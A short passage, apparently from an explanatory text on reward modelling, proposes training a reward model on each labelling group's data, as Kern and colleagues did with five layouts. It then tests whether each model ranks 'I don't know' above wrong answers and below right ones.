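Finally, the developer could train a reward model on each group's labels, as Kern and colleagues did with their five layouts. The developer could then test the models on new questions with known answers and compare how often each one scores "I don't know" above a wrong answer and below a right one.
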